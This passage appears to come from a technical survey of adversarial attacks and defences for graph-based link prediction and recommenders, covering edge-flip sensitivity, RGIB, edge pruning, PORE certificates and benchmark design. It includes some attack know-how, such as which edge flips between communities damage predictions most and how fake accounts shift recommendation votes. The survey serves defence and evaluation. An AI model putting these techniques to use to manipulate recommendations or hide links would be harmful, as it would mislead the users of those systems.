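Retraining for every flip is slow. One shortcut moves only the embeddings of i and j and keeps the others in place. A second avoids retraining altogether:

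s(i, j) ≈ ½ Σ (∂p/∂a_ij)² / (p(1 − p))

where a_ij is the flipped entry of the adjacency matrix. The derivative is squared because the measure is at its minimum, zero, when the graph is unchanged, so its slope there is zero too. The derivative itself comes from the distance an embedding has to move to remain the best fit, much as in Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepWalk.

On the graph of 1,222 political blogs, full retraining took 45 seconds per flip and the formula took 0.0012 seconds. Testing all 746,000 pairs one after another would take more than a year with retraining and about 15 minutes with the formula. The formula's rankings agreed with those from retraining at 0.97 or higher on five networks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is less reliable for measuring the size of a flip's effect. For a pair that moves from 0.01 to 0.11, a formula of this kind would give about 0.5 instead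 of 0.08.

The most damaging flips usually joined or separated communities. In a network of 105 books about US politics, the most damaging deletion removed the link between a neutral book and a liberal book, which was the only link either had outside its own group. This had about 500 times the effect of deleting a link between two well-connected liberal books. The most damaging additions mostly joined conservative books to liberal ones. In a karate club's friendship network, the most damaging deletion was within a community, but it cut one member off completely, which would be easy to notice.

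These scores add up changes over the whole graph, so a high score doesn't mean that a flip would hide or promote a particular link. The derivative could also rank flips for one target pair, but its fast version counts only flips that touch one of the pair's two nodes, so it would miss every indirect attack.

### Training on a graph that contains false edges

Adversarial training tries to make the model more stable. At each step, it finds a small change to the input that strongly affects the output, and trains the model to resist that change. Chen and colleagues suggest using their sensitivity formula this way but leave it to future work. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *PORE* that several groups have used adversarial training for recommender systems, but that it does not provably protect against attacks that adapt to it.

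In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a recommender defence and an attack against each other. The resulting attack was a greater threat than the version developed without the defence.

False edges cause a problem in link prediction that they don't cause in node classification. If someone adds a fake friendship between Ana and Dan, it changes the graph from which the model computes embeddings. It can also become a training example telling the model that Ana and Dan are a true pair. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, call this bilateral noise, and their method, RGIB, deals with both sides. If H is the model's representation of the pairs, Ã the noisy graph and Ỹ the noisy labels, RGIB maximises I(H; Ỹ), the information that H carries about the labels, while limiting

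- I(H; Ã | Ỹ), what H picks up from the graph beyond what the labels tell it;
- I(H; Ỹ | Ã), what H picks up from the labels beyond what the graph tells it;
- the entropy of H, which has to stay high enough that the pairs don't all end up looking alike.

These quantities are hard to compute, so the paper offers two approximations. The two-copy version makes two randomly altered copies of the graph and trains the model to give each node pair similar representations in both copies and different pairs dissimilar ones. The filtering version uses a copy of the model to score the observed edges and keeps mainly those scored with high confidence, as both input and labels.

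With random false edges and labels, each at 60% of the original number, the AUC on Cora was 0.697 for an ordinary GCN and 0.834 for the two-copy version. The paper also tested a fixed attack, in which Nettack added edges to the graph before training. The table shows the AUC.

| Network | Model | No attack | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | undefended | 0.869 | 0.797 | 0.767 | 0.701 |
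| Cora | two-copy | 0.926 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| Cora | filtering | 0.876 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Citeseer | undefended | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Citeseer | two-copy | 0.915 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Citeseer | filtering | 0.842 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.789 |

The two-copy version scored highest in most columns, but largely because its score was already higher before any attack. On Citeseer, it lost more than the undefended model at every level of attack. The filtering version lost less than the undefended model in all six comparisons, so there is better evidence that it is robust.

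The test also compared Nettack, which was designed to change node labels, with random false edges. On Citeseer, the undefended model scored 0.805, 0.771 and 0.758 with random edges added, and Nettack did slightly less damage than these edges at the two lower attack levels. On Cora, Nettack did more damage, by up to 0.048. This fits Gupta and Chakraborty's finding that an attack can harm label prediction much more than random changes do without having the same advantage on link prediction.

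Neither the random noise nor Nettack adapts to RGIB. Both tests only add edges, so they don't show whether RGIB helps against edge deletions, which many attacks use to hide a link.

### Deleting suspicious edges

Many defences for node classifiers delete edges that look out of place. One, known as Jaccard, removes edges between nodes whose features have little in common. This can work well for predicting labels in a citation network, because a paper's subject is usually still clear after it loses a few unusual citations, but in link prediction those citations are part of what the model has to learn.

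In RGIB's experiments, Jaccard, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes, lowered the AUC on all six clean networks, including from 0.869 to 0.841 on Cora and from 0.918 to 0.883 on PubMed. It raised the AUC by less than 0.01 on Cora with false edges and labels, but lowered it from 0.786 to 0.747 on Citeseer with 20% noise. Jaccard may have lowered the AUC because it is likely to remove many links between communities, which affected CNE's predictions most in the sensitivity study.

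In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the most effective defence on citation networks was GNNGuard. With it in place, evasion attacks that changed a single edge flipped only about 5% of target labels on average. On the Chameleon network, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack then flipped any label. That counts as a perfect result in a test of node classification, but a link predictor would have had no edges to learn from.

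Pruning can still be useful if it takes the pair into account, as Dong and colleagues' method does.

### Guarantees for pairs

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, whereas a certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. For node labels, *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class under all permitted edge changes. If the bound is positive, no permitted attack can change the label. For labels of nodes or whole graphs, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a vote among many classifiers. If the winning class leads by 11 votes, for example, the guarantee covers a perturbation of size 5.

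PORE provably guarantees that at least r items from a chosen set will appear among a user's top N recommendations, whatever ratings up to e fake accounts give. The set can be the user's current recommendations or a single item, so the guarantee can cover a single target pair of user and item.

The method trains many ordinary recommenders, each on the ratings of s users drawn at random from all n. Each recommender votes for one item for every user in its sample, and the site recommends the N items with the most votes. A fake account can influence only the samples that include it. Let p_i be the share of all possible samples that vote for item i for a given user. Adding e fake accounts creates new samples, and the number that contain both this user and a fake account, divided by the original number of samples, is

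σ = (s / n′) × C(n′, s) / C(n, s) − s / n, where n′ = n + e

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. In the worst case, all these new votes go to the attacker's items. Item i therefore stays ahead of item j if p_i > p_j + σ.

On MovieLens-100K, with 943 users and samples of 200, σ is 0.057 for one fake account and 0.129 for two. Suppose an item has a vote share of 0.10 and every other item has at most 0.01. With one fake account, no other item can exceed 0.067, so the item stays first. With two fake accounts, a single rival could reach 0.139 and overtake it. To push the item off a top-ten list, the attacker has to lift ten rivals above it, and they must share the new votes. Their combined share can be at most 10 × 0.01 + 0.129 = 0.229, an average of about 0.023 each, so the item is certain to stay on the list.

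PORE's main advance over an earlier certificate for classifiers is that it counts rival items together. When Jia and colleagues adapted the earlier certificate to recommendations on a dataset of 10 million ratings, a single fake account reduced its guarantee to zero.

No site could train a recommender on every possible sample, so PORE trains 100,000 recommenders by default and uses confidence intervals for the vote shares, which keeps the chance of a wrong guarantee for any user below 0.1%. The voting had little effect on accuracy. The share of top-ten recommendations that matched users' held-out ratings went from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens-100K and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens-1M.

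The guarantee protects against removing a recommendation better than against adding one. If seven of a user's ten recommendations are certain to stay, the attacker's product could still take one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues don't bound how many people would see a promoted item, and they leave that to future work. The calculation also has to start from ratings free of fake accounts, and a site may not have such data. It assumes that the attacker adds accounts but leaves existing ratings alone, so it doesn't cover someone who deletes friendships to hide a link.

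PORE lets each fake account rate every item, which few real users would do. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) adapts the same type of guarantee to recommenders that use graphs, and limits each fake account to τ edges. It randomly deletes users with probability p_n and edges with probability p_e, so the chance of making all ρ fake accounts harmless is

(p_n + (1 − p_n) p_e^τ)^ρ

With five fake accounts and both probabilities at 0.9, this is 0.71 if each account has ten edges, but only 0.59 if the number of edges is unlimited.

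### What a fair test requires

Without a guarantee, the evidence for an attack or defence depends on the quality of the experiment. The 2026 benchmark ran more than 453,000 experiments on node classification to measure how much the set-up affects the results. It tuned the models under attack, ran each test three times on each of five data splits, and included both targets with many edges and targets with few.

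These choices changed the results considerably. One attack's success rate against the same type of model differed by an average of 15 percentage points between tuned and untuned versions. Attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets, even without a defence. A simple baseline, which picks edges by node degree and features, was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models on citation networks. The benchmark doesn't include attacks tailored to each defence, so even its results may overstate how well the defences work.

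Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to measure stability without depending on a particular task. They keep the trained model fixed and calculate the average squared distance its embeddings move when the graph changes. For a model that only adds up neighbours' features, changing one edge between u and v contributes K_uu + K_vv to this distance, where K_uv is the average product of the features of u and v. Two changes that share a node also interact. For example, if K_uu = K_vv = K_ww = 1 and K_vw = 0.8, linking u to both v and w gives a squared distance of 5.6, while linking u to v and unlinking it from w gives only 2.4.

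Their attack chooses edges that make this movement large. They compared it with random changes and a worst-case attack at the same budget, and repeated the classification tests on ten trained models. Their attack lowered accuracy most in eight of nine comparisons, but movement alone was a poor predictor of damage. In one test on Cora, the worst-case attack moved the embeddings 17 times as far as random changes did, yet left accuracy higher (73.8% compared with 71.8%). The study tested node and graph classification but not link prediction, where movement could be an even poorer predictor, since rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged.

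The two kinds of study also reach different conclusions about DICE in its original form, which deletes edges within communities and adds edges between them. Zhang and colleagues explain theoretically why this can move embeddings far. In the CNE study's network of political books, the deletions with the least effect on link predictions were within communities, so Chen and colleagues suggest that DICE may not suit attacks on links.

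Studies of link prediction have met these standards unevenly. The test of reliable queries used 2,000 simulated attacks and compared equal numbers of verified answers, including random ones. RGIB's experiments were run five times and tested eleven other methods under the same noise. Among the attack studies, Lin and colleagues' tests on SEAL compared pairs with many and few edges but had no simple baseline. Li and colleagues' tests on the variational autoencoder included random and simple attacks at equal budgets, but made only 20 attempts per setting.

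Tuning probably matters as much for predicting links as for predicting labels, since Ma and Wang found that a carefully tuned plain graph autoencoder can match much newer models. The plain autoencoder is also a useful baseline for defences, because it already resisted transferred attacks better than DeepWalk.

Tests should also limit what the defender knows about the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs* (2024), which covers predicting whether a link is positive or negative, the defender sees only the altered graph and knows neither the attack nor its budget. By contrast, the developers of T-SHIELD, a defence for graphs of timed events, tuned it on the same attacks they used to test it.
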